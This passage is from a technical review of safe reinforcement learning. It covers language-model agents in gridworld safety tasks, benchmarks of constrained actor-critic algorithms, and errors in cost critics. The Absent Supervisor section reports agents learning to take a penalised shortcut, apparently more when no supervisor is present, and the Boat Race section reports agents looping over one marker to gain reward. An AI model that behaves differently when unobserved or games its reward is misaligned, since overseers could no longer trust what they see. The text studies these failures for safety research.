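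The objective still favours reaching the goal, which is worth 46 points by the shortest route, so the failure to reach it is a failure of learning. But the objective also gave models that hadn't yet found the goal an incentive to drown. Comparison with the lava results suggests that the lack of a visible penalty for drowning may have contributed to the failure. With the same models and algorithm, training succeeded with lava, which had a visible penalty, and mostly failed with water, which had none. The maps also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changed only the penalty.

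The third task, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut across a tile. Crossing the tile reduces the reward by 30 points, but only in the half of episodes with a supervisor present. The hidden score subtracts 30 points for every crossing. Two of the three runs with the 7 billion parameter model ended with a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. An agent that could earn about 40 without penalties would get these scores by crossing the tile in every episode. The largest model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, which fits an agent that crosses only when the supervisor is absent, although the researchers stopped those runs early to save money.

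The larger model thus did better on both scores by learning the policy that the reward function favours. The remaining gap comes from a fault in the objective. The fourth task, Boat Race, also has a faulty objective but no hazard. The agent should sail laps around a track, but it can earn about as much reward by moving back and forth over one marker, and models of every size learned to do that.

The researchers blame all three failures on poor exploration. In their view, the models are competent enough from the start to find a rewarding strategy at once, and they settle on it before trying anything safer. The researchers tried several remedies besides larger models:

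- A version of the algorithm that gives credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference in the water and supervisor tasks.
- Prompts that urged the model to explore delayed the unsafe policy in the supervisor task but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two didn't help in the supervisor task either.
- A small bonus for randomness changed nothing in the tasks that had failed, and one ten times larger made the models write nonsense.

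Their diagnosis of poor exploration fits the water task, where the models rarely found the goal. It fits the supervisor task less well. A model that explored every route there would still take the unsafe one across the tile when unsupervised, because that earns the most reward.

None of these remedies changed the reward. The obvious experiment in the water task would be to make the 50-point penalty visible. A model that drowned on its second move would then score −52, just below the −50 for wandering until time ran out, so GRPO would no longer favour drowning.

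## Simulated-robot benchmarks: constrained actor-critic algorithms compared

The best policy is much harder to work out for a robot with wheels or legs than for an agent on a small map, so researchers compare algorithms with one another on shared sets of simulated tasks. Most of these algorithms are versions of PPO or TRPO that try to keep the average safety penalty within a limit.

### The usual task

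The best-known set of tasks is Safety-Gymnasium, which Spoor and colleagues used for their sweep. It extends Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. In its Goal task, a small wheeled robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards or knocking over vases, which it detects with simulated distance sensors. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, explain that the robot gains reward for getting closer to the goal and for arriving, and loses reward for moving away. Its return is therefore about zero if it stays still and negative if it retreats.

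In the Circle task, the path with the highest reward also incurs a cost. According to the formulas in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a car earns the most reward by driving fast around a circle with a radius of 1.5. This path crosses two boundary lines, which run 1.125 from the centre, one on each side. Every step beyond a line or outside the circle adds 1 to the cost.

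Most studies use a cost limit of 25 per episode. With 1,000 steps in an episode and a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden area, the robot is allowed to spend up to 2.5 percent of its time there.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They found that PPO and TRPO with a simple Lagrange multiplier kept to the cost limit better than the more elaborate CPO, which exceeded the limit because of errors in its cost predictions.

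### Eight tasks at three levels of difficulty

A much larger comparison comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*. Their simulator runs on a graphics processor, so they could train each agent for 500 million steps and repeat each run with ten random seeds. They built eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and tested plain PPO alongside seven algorithms that take cost into account:

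- PPO-Cost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1.
- PPO-Lagrangian uses the plain multiplier rule, and PPO-PID uses the controller of Stooke and colleagues.
- PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the state and penalises the agent once it has spent the budget.
- P3O raises a penalty on cost while the limit is exceeded and lowers it otherwise.
- FOCOPS looks for the best policy near the current one that meets the limit, much as CPO does, and then fits the network to it.
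- CRPO has no multiplier. It takes a step to raise reward when the cost is within the limit and a step to lower cost when it isn't.

The table covers all 24 combinations of task and level. An algorithm wins a combination if it earns the most reward among the algorithms with an average final cost below 25.

| Algorithm | Cost below 25 | Cost of 30 or less | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 3 | 2 |
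| PPO-Cost | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | 19 | 24 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 24 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 | 23 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian kept cost within the limit of 25 in 96 percent of cases, PPO-PID in 79 percent, PPO-Cost in 50 percent and plain PPO in 12.5 percent. The difference between the first two is smaller than it looks, because cost below the limit carries no penalty. A successful constrained algorithm therefore often settles right at the limit, and whether it ends at 24.9 or 25.3 is largely luck. PPO-PID's five failures all had costs between 25.2 and 26.5, while PPO-Cost's ranged from 33.8 to 418.

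The strict cut-off also affects how many wins each algorithm has. If costs of up to 30 counted as safe, CRPO would have seven wins, P3O and FOCOPS six each, and PPO-Lagrangian none. Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest algorithms, but the order of the top three depends on whether a cost of 26 counts as safe.

PPO-Cost kept within the cost limit in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, but in only two at the hardest. In Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal among hazards, the results suggest that the cause was poor learning rather than a penalty weight of 1 being too small. At the easiest level, PPO-Cost earned a reward of 26.9 with a cost of 150.8, while FOCOPS earned 64.3 with a cost of 24.4. The FOCOPS policy has more reward and less cost, so it would score higher under any positive penalty weight. Unless discounting changes the comparison, PPO-Cost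 failed to find a policy that scores higher on its own objective.

Plain PPO had trouble learning too. On the middle level of Point Goal, it earned a reward of 30.0, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 and stayed within the cost limit. A limit only rules out policies, so an algorithm that always found the best policy would earn at least as much without one.

The hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk forward with four of its feet off the floor, produced both kinds of degenerate policy.

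| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15.6 | 135.9 |
| PPO-Cost | 17.5 | 115.8 |
| PPO-Sauté | 17.0 | 107.2 |
| P3O | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, FOCOPS and CRPO | 0.0 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

Three algorithms produced robots that walked on the forbidden feet, and the other five produced robots that earned almost no reward. P3O's reward of 0.1 counts as one of its eight wins. None of the algorithms found a useful gait within the limit, so the results don't show whether one exists. If no such gait exists, not walking is the correct solution to the constrained problem, and the designer needs to change the task or the limit.

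### Settings, seeds and the course of training

Tomilin and colleagues took their basic PPO settings from a library tuned for walking robots with no safety constraint. When they varied these settings on three of the easiest-level tasks, with three seeds each, the rankings changed. Tightening PPO's limit on policy changes from 30 to 10 percent raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward in Point Push from 25 to 81, PPO-PID's from 31 to 81 and P3O's from 34 to 82, with costs still close to 25. FOCOPS, which does not use this setting, earned 50. The main comparison used the 30 percent limit, so FOCOPS's win there may well be due more to PPO's settings than to how each algorithm handles cost.

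PPO-Sauté failed to do the Point Goal task within the cost limit at any of the three penalties tested for exceeding the budget, though the type of failure depended on the penalty. With a penalty of 1, it earned a reward of 34.6 at a cost of 93.6. A penalty of 5 lowered the reward to 20.1 but hardly reduced the cost. A penalty of 20 reduced the cost to 12.2, but the reward fell to −11.2.

The number of seeds also affects how precise the results are. On the easiest level, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 90 percent either side of the average with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to agree. Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway still had intervals of about 30 percent with ten seeds, so small differences in these tasks are weak evidence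 that one algorithm is better.

A policy that ends training with a low cost can also have done a good deal of harm during training. In Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot must run below a speed limit, P3O's cost exceeded the cost limit by more than 25 on average during training, although it ended below the limit. As its designers intended, PPO-PID exceeded the cost limit less than PPO-Lagrangian did in every easiest-level task where either algorithm exceeded it.

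Tomilin and colleagues also tried training a policy with PPO, which ignored safety costs, and then switching to a constrained algorithm for the second half of training. This resembles phasing in a penalty, and the results were similarly mixed. The switch helped in Walker Pathway, where using a constrained algorithm from the start had produced overcautious robots, but it did not help in Point Goal. When a robot arm had to reach past hazards, every algorithm except FOCOPS ended above the cost limit.

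### SAC with and without a multiplier

PPO and most related algorithms are on-policy. To see whether an off-policy algorithm does better, Tomilin and colleagues ran SAC on four tasks at the easiest level. Without a multiplier, SAC exceeded the cost limit in all four. One of them was Humanoid Height, where a robot has to move forward under a low ceiling, and plain PPO had stayed within the limit on that task.

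SAC with a multiplier met the cost limit in all four tasks. It earned a reward of 4,988 in Humanoid Height, against 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, and slightly more than PPO-Lagrangian in the robot-arm task. PPO-Lagrangian earned more in Point Goal and in Ant Velocity, a speed-limited run with a four-legged robot. SAC's costs in those two tasks were only 5.4 and 0.4, so it gave up reward to be safer than the limit required. Neither algorithm was better overall, and SAC took about three times as long to train for the same number of steps.

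### Another rule for the multiplier

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative to the plain multiplier rule and the PID controller, which has three gains to tune. Their rule is based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering, and differs from the PID rule in two ways. First, the target for the cost starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit, so the multiplier doesn't respond to the whole excess at once. Second, the rule estimates how erratically the cost is changing and recalculates its gains during training.

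They tested all three rules with PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3 on twelve combinations of robot and task, using five seeds, a cost limit of 25 and 4 million steps per run. Their main measure was the share of training episodes with a cost above the limit. The table gives the results for CarButton, where a car must press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles.

| Algorithm | Plain rule | PID | ADRC |
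|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| TRPO | 74% | 69% | 53% |
| DDPG | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| TD3 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

A policy can exceed the cost limit of 25 in about 50 percent of its episodes and still meet the constraint, which applies to the average cost. This happens if its average is exactly 25 and its costs are spread evenly around that average. PPO with ADRC, however, had an average cost of 34 during training, which is above the limit. The average was 84 with the plain rule and 69 with the PID rule.

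The improvement for PPO is also uncertain. In a second experiment on the same task, PPO exceeded the limit in 93.7 percent of episodes with ADRC and 99.9 percent with either of the other rules. The paper also reports the same figures for DDPG, TD3 and TRPO under CarPush in one place and under CarGoal in another, with some of the plain and PID results swapped, so at least one set of labels is wrong.

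ADRC may reduce violations partly because it applies a stronger penalty. The PID rule in these tests multiplied the running total of excess cost by 0.01. ADRC multiplies it by 0.1ω, where ω is the number it recalculates. ω must exceed a lower bound of at least (L − 0.1)/0.01, where L is an estimate of how sharply the cost's behaviour changes. If L is 0.2, ω must be above 10, which makes the multiplier more than 1, over a hundred times the PID rule's.

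The researchers also tested ADRC with its gains fixed to match the PID rule's. On CarButton, PPO's violation rate rose to 99.9 percent, the same as with PID. TRPO's rate rose from 26 to 72 percent, compared with 85 percent for PID. Most of ADRC's advantage over PID on this task therefore came from its changing gains. A PID controller with larger gains might have done nearly as well.

Lower violation rates sometimes came with lower rewards. On the one-legged Hopper, ADRC reduced TRPO's violation rate during training from 39 to 1 percent, while the average reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081. But in a separate test of trained policies on the same robot, ADRC had both the higher reward and the lower violation rate.

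Zhang and colleagues illustrate the remaining harm with one long test run of TRPO in the Circle task. Over 5,000 steps, the car spent 496 steps in forbidden areas after training with the plain rule, 320 with PID and 132 with ADRC. With the plain rule, the car had learned to avoid the lines at the sides but not to stay inside the circle. The three totals are about 99, 64 and 26 steps per 1,000, all above the limit, though ADRC's is only slightly above it.

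DDPG and TD3 broke the limit in nearly every CarButton episode under all three multiplier rules, so the rule was not the main problem. Their critics may have been the cause. But when a faster car did the button task under the plain rule, these off-policy algorithms broke the limit less often than PPO. DDPG exceeded it in 76 percent of episodes and TD3 in 72 percent, compared with 97 percent for PPO.

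The studies seem to disagree about PPO-Lagrangian, which nearly always met the limit in one and usually broke it on CarButton in the other. Part of the difference comes from what they measured. Tomilin and colleagues measured the final average cost after 500 million steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted every episode in runs less than a hundredth as long. An algorithm can exceed the limit early in training and meet it later. The tasks and settings also differed.

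The two studies also differ on how much the PID controller's gains matter. Zhang and colleagues found that reducing one gain from 1 to 0.001 raised PPO's violation rate in CarPush from 51 to 99.8 percent. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the other two gains, the final cost nearly always stayed close to 25.

### A cost limit of zero

A limit of 25 makes no sense if harm means hitting a person, so Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero. They compared ten published algorithms with their own, SB-TRPO, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used the hardest version of each navigation task, trained for 20 million steps and ran five seeds.

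The method responds to a weakness in CPO. Suppose a robot can reach its goal only through a doorway. Beyond it, one move leads safely to the goal and another sometimes causes harm. At first the robot picks between them partly at random, so going through the doorway carries some risk. Until CPO can meet the limit, its updates only reduce cost. Going through the doorway more often would always add some risk, so CPO never makes it more likely, even as the robot learns which move is safe. The robot ends up going through no more often than it did at the start, though it could have learned to do so safely every time.

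SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available, usually 75 percent, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. With the fraction set to 100 percent, it becomes CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that with exact updates and a finite number of states, SB-TRPO reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

The table shows eight of the eleven algorithms on Point Goal, in order of return. CUP and C-TRPO are related to CPO. CUP corrects each update to bring the policy back towards the limit, and C-TRPO reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies.

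| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Episodes without any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| PPO-PID | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

The algorithms at the top reached the goal more often and caused a lot of harm. Those at the bottom caused less harm but did worse at the task than a robot that never moved, so their robots must have moved away from the goal. These robots still came to harm in more than a tenth of episodes.

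CPO had a lower average cost than PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian in all seven tasks, the reverse of the 2019 result, but its return was negative in five. With a limit of 25, CPO's errors can leave it slightly above the limit while it still optimizes reward. With a limit of zero, it only reduces cost for much of its training. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the direction of CPO's updates in the Circle task and finding that most of them either did not raise reward or lowered it.

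The results of multiplier methods depend heavily on how training happens to go, because a multiplier at zero can only rise. On the Hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian completed 60 percent of episodes without harm, with a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points between runs. Five runs would give almost the same figures if three were always safe and two were never safe.

FOCOPS did far worse here than in the tests with a limit of 25, where it was especially good at navigation. Besides the different limit, the tests may have capped the multiplier differently. Wagner and colleagues list a single value of 2 for the multiplier in FOCOPS and CUP, which looks like an upper bound, while Tomilin and colleagues let the multiplier in FOCOPS rise to 100. A cap of 2 could explain why FOCOPS and CUP were the two most reckless algorithms on Point Goal. With legged robots in the tests at 25, FOCOPS was too cautious.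 At the easiest level of Walker Pathway, it earned 877, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 8,974 within the same limit.

SB-TRPO struck a better balance between reward and safety than most of its rivals, but its researchers chose the 75 percent setting after trying several values on these tasks, while the other algorithms ran with default settings. Tuning the others might narrow the gap. Loosening the limit to 15 made them less safe on the easier tasks for little extra reward, and raised their reward only modestly on the harder ones. No algorithm came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, so Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards when a robot is put to use.

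### Tasks where doing nothing causes harm

A simulated robot can usually avoid violating safety constraints by staying still, but many industrial systems can't avoid violations by doing nothing. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine environments based on planning and scheduling problems, including power grids, chemical plants and supply chains. In one, the agent decides where to build generators and how much power to send between regions. Failing to meet a region's demand violates a constraint, so an agent that builds nothing may save money but still breaks the constraint. In another, the agent switches existing generators on and off, and unmet demand reduces its reward instead. The designer therefore determines whether inaction is treated as unsafe or only as unprofitable by choosing where to count the shortfall.

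These environments also correct many impossible actions before carrying them out. If the agent schedules a larger batch of chemicals than the stock allows, the simulator reduces the batch and adds a cost for the difference. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues also prevents some of the harm by correcting actions, but it adds no cost for the correction. Ramanujam and colleagues tested several on-policy algorithms and found that some of the tasks were manageable, while others exposed basic limitations of current methods.

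### Typical failures by family

The failures in the table come from a few studies, often run with default settings, so they are tendencies, not fixed properties of the algorithms.

| Family | Typical failure | Disagreement or possible effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or SAC without a constraint | Reckless | PPO sometimes earned less than constrained algorithms, so its settings were probably poor |
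| PPO with a fixed penalty | Reckless on harder tasks | The main comparison used only one penalty weight |
| PPO or TRPO with the plain multiplier rule | Oscillating early in training; unstable across seeds at a limit of zero | Nearly always within the limit after long training, but usually over it in short runs on CarButton |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | Refusing at a limit of zero | Studies disagree on how much the gains matter |
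| PPO or TRPO with ADRC | Reckless in some of the hardest tasks, though less so than with other rules | Stronger gains may explain much of its advantage |
| CPO and C-TRPO | Refusing at a limit of zero | CPO kept to the limit less well than multiplier methods in 2019, but had lower costs than they did at zero |
| FOCOPS | Refusing with legged robots; reckless in navigation at a limit of zero | A low cap on the multiplier may explain the recklessness |
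| P3O | Reckless during training, with costs near the limit at the end | A change to one PPO setting more than doubled its reward in Point Push |
| CRPO | Slightly over the limit | Its wins rise from three to seven if costs up to 30 count as safe |
| PPO-Sauté | Reckless or refusing, depending on its settings | The size of its penalty can decide which |
| DDPG or TD3 with a multiplier | Reckless on CarButton under every rule | Safer than PPO when a faster car did the same task |
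| SAC with a multiplier | Overcautious in two of four tasks | Earned more than PPO-Lagrangian in the other two |

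## Studies of why critics miss rare dangers

In the CarButton tests, DDPG and TD3 broke the cost limit in nearly every episode, regardless of which rule was used to set the multiplier. A multiplier only scales the cost critic's estimates. If those estimates are about the same for a dangerous action and a safe one, a larger multiplier doesn't push the actor toward the safe one. Several kinds of error can make the estimates this similar, and they don't all affect the same algorithms.

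### Too few examples of harm

Suppose a replay buffer holds 1 million transitions, of which 100 are harmful. If each update draws 256 transitions at random, a harmful one appears on average once every 39 updates. The other 38 updates adjust the critic using only harmless data. Because the critic uses the same network weights for every situation, these updates can also shift its estimates near the hazard.

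If an on-policy algorithm collects 20,000 steps per batch and harm occurs once in 10,000 steps, each batch contains two examples of harm on average. By chance, about 14 percent of batches contain none, and another 14 percent contain four or more.

With one update per step, an off-policy algorithm draws each stored accident about 256 times before overwriting it, whereas PPO typically makes about ten passes over a batch. When accidents are rare, an on-policy algorithm can therefore train on batches that contain none, and an off-policy algorithm can go many updates without drawing one. If an accident happens once in a million steps, the buffer holds about one example, and drawing it 256 times doesn't show the critic which similar situations are dangerous.

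A designer could put one harmful transition into every batch of 256. Harm would then appear 39 times as often as it actually occurs, and the critic would overestimate the risk unless the update reduced that transition's weight by the same factor.

### Cost estimates that are too low

TD3 and SAC train two reward critics and use the lower estimate to reduce overestimation. For costs, the cautious choice is the higher estimate. Suppose an action has a true expected cost of 0.2, and two critics are each equally likely, independently, to estimate 0.1 or 0.3. The lower estimate averages 0.15 and the higher one 0.25. A programmer who applies the reward critics' rule to the cost critics will therefore tend to underestimate danger. This mistake can't arise when the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward, because the lower estimate of the combined total is the cautious choice.

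In *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026) use the higher of two cost estimates with both SAC and TD3. An extra network shrinks each part of the robot's action when the predicted cost is high. Its training objective penalises scaling factors close to zero, to stop it from freezing the robot. On five running tasks with a speed limit, the method reduced the total cost during training by a factor of up to 126 compared with earlier methods. The comparison doesn't show how much of this reduction came from using the higher estimate. The method also assumes that smaller actions are safer, which suits tasks with a speed limit but not a car that needs to brake hard.

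Underestimation can arise even with a single cost critic. Suppose the robot has two actions, each with a true cost of 0.2 and an estimate that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. If the actor picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate averages 0.15, which is below the true cost. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is nearly always 0.1. Algorithms that learn one step at a time use these low estimates as targets for earlier states, so the error can build up.

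Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this bias in SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. They compared the critic's cost estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. On two example tasks, the estimates were much too low and the policies broke the cost limit.

They point out that errors in cost estimates do more damage than errors in reward estimates. A reward critic can be wrong about every value and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic's values matter too, because they are compared with a fixed limit. Suppose the two-route robot has a limit of 0.05 and a true cost of 0.06. If the critic estimates the cost at 0.045, the multiplier falls when it should rise. Algorithms that update the multiplier from the critic's estimates, such as the version of SAC by Yang and colleagues, are the most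 vulnerable to this error.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose training several cost critics from different starting weights. Their algorithm, CAL, uses the average of the estimates plus k times their standard deviation, so it assigns an action a higher cost when the critics' estimates differ more. It also adds a penalty on the squared excess over the limit, to reduce oscillation. CAL matched the rewards of leading on-policy algorithms with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. With k at zero, violations rose sharply, and in two navigation tasks the policy never settled within the limit. Setting k too high lowered the reward, so the designer has to tune it.

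CAL also ran on a real advertising platform, where the constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. In the last of four weeks, its violation rate was 17.3 percent, modestly lower than the 19.5 to 23.1 percent for four other methods, and it brought in more than twice as much revenue as any of them.

Disagreement between critics is a poor indicator of danger when harm is rare. CAL is designed to overestimate costs, but in a button-pressing task its estimates weren't high early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of costs. All the critics learn from the same data, so if those data contain no harm, the critics may well agree that there is no danger. The standard deviation of their estimates then adds almost nothing to the overall cost estimate.

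In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) correct reward and cost estimates in opposite directions. Each of their critics estimates a range of possible outcomes instead of a single average. The algorithm pools these estimates, then drops the highest for reward and the lowest for cost. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't control the cost of exploration early in training, when the critics have too little data to estimate cost reliably.

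They also describe underestimating cost as a particular difficulty for off-policy methods, but on-policy algorithms can also underestimate it. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared cost estimates with the average of 1,000 episodes for CPO and the PID multiplier method. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training in several environments. Like Wu and colleagues, the researchers attribute this to choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates. But their formal argument assumes an actor that directly follows the critic's slope, as DDPG's does. CPO doesn't work that way, so their explanation is less convincing than their measurement.

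Comparing a critic's estimates with measured cost tests the critic directly, and could help settle whether PPO's trouble with moving predators began in the critic. But the test episodes must also contain enough harm to measure. If disasters are so rare that none occur, a critic that predicts no danger will look accurate.

### Setting the multiplier from measured cost

Robots that rely on camera images can also miss a hazard because it is out of view. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained a variant of SAC on six navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The agent first learned to compress its recent images and actions into a short description of its situation, which the actor and critics then used.

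At first, the researchers found that bias in the cost critic was enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy. Techniques from TD3 did not solve the problem. The researchers blame the limited view, the off-policy data and the one-step updates, but don't say whether the critic's estimates were too low or too high. Next, they stopped using the critic to set λ and instead updated λ from the actual cost of each training episode, as Stooke and colleagues had done. The agent then learned policies within the limit in nearly all the tasks. The exception was a four-legged robot, which slightly exceeded the limit until they tripled λ's learning rate, a change that also reduced its reward somewhat.

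This remedy corrects the size of the penalty, but the actor still depends on the cost critic to learn which actions to avoid.

How much an error matters also depends on how the algorithm uses the estimate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, built five safe-learning methods on TD3. One of them, Recovery RL, hands control to a recovery policy when the estimated risk passes a threshold, so if the critic misses a danger, the recovery policy doesn't take over. In a task with a speed limit, Recovery RL still exceeded the limit on 15.1 percent of steps after training. The researchers blame errors in its risk critic, but they didn't test this separately. Their own method also relies on a learned cost critic, but it exceeded the limit on only 0.6 percent of steps. It trains the actor to keep the estimated cost low, then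 adjusts each action until the estimate is below a threshold.

### Cost estimates that are too high

Raising all the risk estimates can also hide a hazard. Suppose a conservative critic estimates the risk as 0.9 on the short route and 0.85 on the detour, instead of 0.2 and 0.02. At P = 30, the two routes appear to be worth −19 and −20.5, so the robot refuses the task. If it can't refuse, it takes the short route. The difference in estimated risk shrinks from 0.18 to 0.05, which raises the penalty needed to favour the detour from 16.7 to 60.

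The actors of DDPG, TD3 and SAC are the most exposed, because they learn from how the critic's estimates change with the action. Adding the same amount to every estimate does not affect those changes. Gao and colleagues tried replacing the extra cost that their method assigns to dangerous situations with a fixed cost of 3, 5 or 15. The agents earned less reward, and they broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3.

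Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics often flatten the slope of their cost estimates or inflate them where there is no danger. Their Uncertain Safety Critic raises cost estimates most where the critic is uncertain, and doubles the upward pressure where the predicted cost is above the batch average. It measures uncertainty by calculating how much a small change to each stored transition would alter the critic. A large effect suggests that the critic has little other data about the situation.

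A further step moves the critic's estimates for the most uncertain transitions towards its estimates for similar transitions that it is confident about. Costs were higher in all six tasks when the researchers left this step out. In principle, though, the step could make the critic miss a small hazard surrounded by familiar, safe states.

The researchers checked the slopes by comparing each critic's map of danger with the true one in CarGoal2, where a car drives to a goal among many hazards. The mean squared error of the slope was 0.58 for a standard cost critic, 1.95 for a conservative one and 0.10 for theirs. The fall from 0.58 to 0.10 is the 83 percent improvement given in the paper's abstract. The conservative critic separated safe areas from unsafe ones better than the other two, so its main fault on this map was its slopes.

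The table gives the average reward and cost per episode in five of the tasks. In the sixth, the methods hardly differed.

| Task | DDPG alone: reward, cost | Standard critic: reward, cost | Conservative critic: reward, cost | Uncertain Safety Critic: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 8.74, 5.36 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20, 9.50 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
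| CarButton2 | 7.51, 10.30 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| Robot arm | −4.36, 8.19 | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71, 21.82 | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic earned the most reward in four of these tasks while keeping costs fairly low. The abstract also reports about 40 percent fewer violations, but that is compared with DDPG without a cost critic in CarButton1. In that task, the standard and conservative critics both had slightly lower costs than the Uncertain Safety Critic.

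The results are also mixed on whether conservative critics hold agents back. The conservative critic earned more reward than the standard one in four of the five tasks, and in CarButton2 the standard critic made the car overcautious. In CarGoal2, the error in the conservative critic's slopes was nearly twenty times the new critic's, yet its reward was only 0.19 lower and its cost 0.23 higher. More accurate slopes seem to help, but less than one would expect from the difference in error.

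### Forgetting a danger after learning to avoid it

An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard stops collecting examples of it. If its replay buffer holds a million transitions, a million safe steps will overwrite every recorded accident. The critic's estimates near the hazard can then drift until the agent returns there, comes to harm and has to learn to avoid it again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) named this problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder uphill forever.

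The researchers demonstrated the problem with DQN in a very simple game. The agent stands on a hill and moves up or down. It earns more the higher it stands, but if it climbs too far, it falls off the edge and the episode ends. The best policy is to climb until the edge is near and then step back. DQN soon learned to do this, but with further training it went back to climbing regardless of its position and fell again. Nearly all of its recent experience came from positions away from the edge, where climbing earned more. The researchers also ran tests on a pole-balancing task and several Atari games.

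Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The algorithm keeps a separate store of the states that came shortly before past catastrophes, so safe experience can't overwrite them. Half of each training batch for the fear network comes from this store, so the network sees these states often even though they are rare. The algorithm then subtracts the estimated probability, multiplied by a fear weight, from DQN's training target. On the hill, the agent with intrinsic fear learned to stay away from the edge, and the method also improved results in some of the Atari games.

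Fear works like a learned proximity penalty, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the original best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in states that the fear network marks as dangerous, the new best policy's average reward is lower by at most the fear weight times ε. Fear lowers the original policy's average score by no more than this amount, and the new policy scores at least as high. The new policy's true reward is at least as high as its score because fear only subtracts. With a fear weight of 5 and ε at 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.05 reward per step. The guarantee is weak for tasks like the narrow passage beside the hazard, where the best policy spends much of its time close to danger.

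On-policy algorithms discard their data sooner than DQN, so they should be at least as prone to forgetting, but the 2016 experiments don't test this. There is little later evidence. Gao and colleagues cited the 2016 work and gave their agents a memory of unsafe states. A new state incurred an extra cost if it resembled the states in memory. They added this to CPO and the PID method and tested it on four navigation and four running tasks. Violations fell without a loss of reward, and in the running tasks the agents stayed within the limit throughout training.

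However, this memory keeps only the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited. The weight on the extra cost also shrinks as updates accumulate, so that the critic can converge to the true cost. An agent that has been safe for a long time would therefore have few unsafe states in memory and little extra cost when forgetting becomes a danger. The results are better evidence that a memory corrects underestimates of cost than that it prevents forgetting.

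### Clipped rewards

Many training programs clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep updates stable. Suppose one route has a 3 percent chance of a scratch, with a penalty of 1, and another has a 2 percent chance of hitting a person, with a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalties are 0.03 and 20. After clipping, both harms carry a penalty of 1, so the expected penalties become 0.03 and 0.02, and the agent chooses the route that risks hitting a person. The critic can estimate the clipped rewards perfectly and still miss the difference in severity, because clipping removes it before learning starts.

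For the two-route robot, an ordinary step stays at −0.5 and a step with harm becomes −1, so the effective penalty is 0.5 for any P of 0.5 or more. The stricter Atari rule leaves no penalty.

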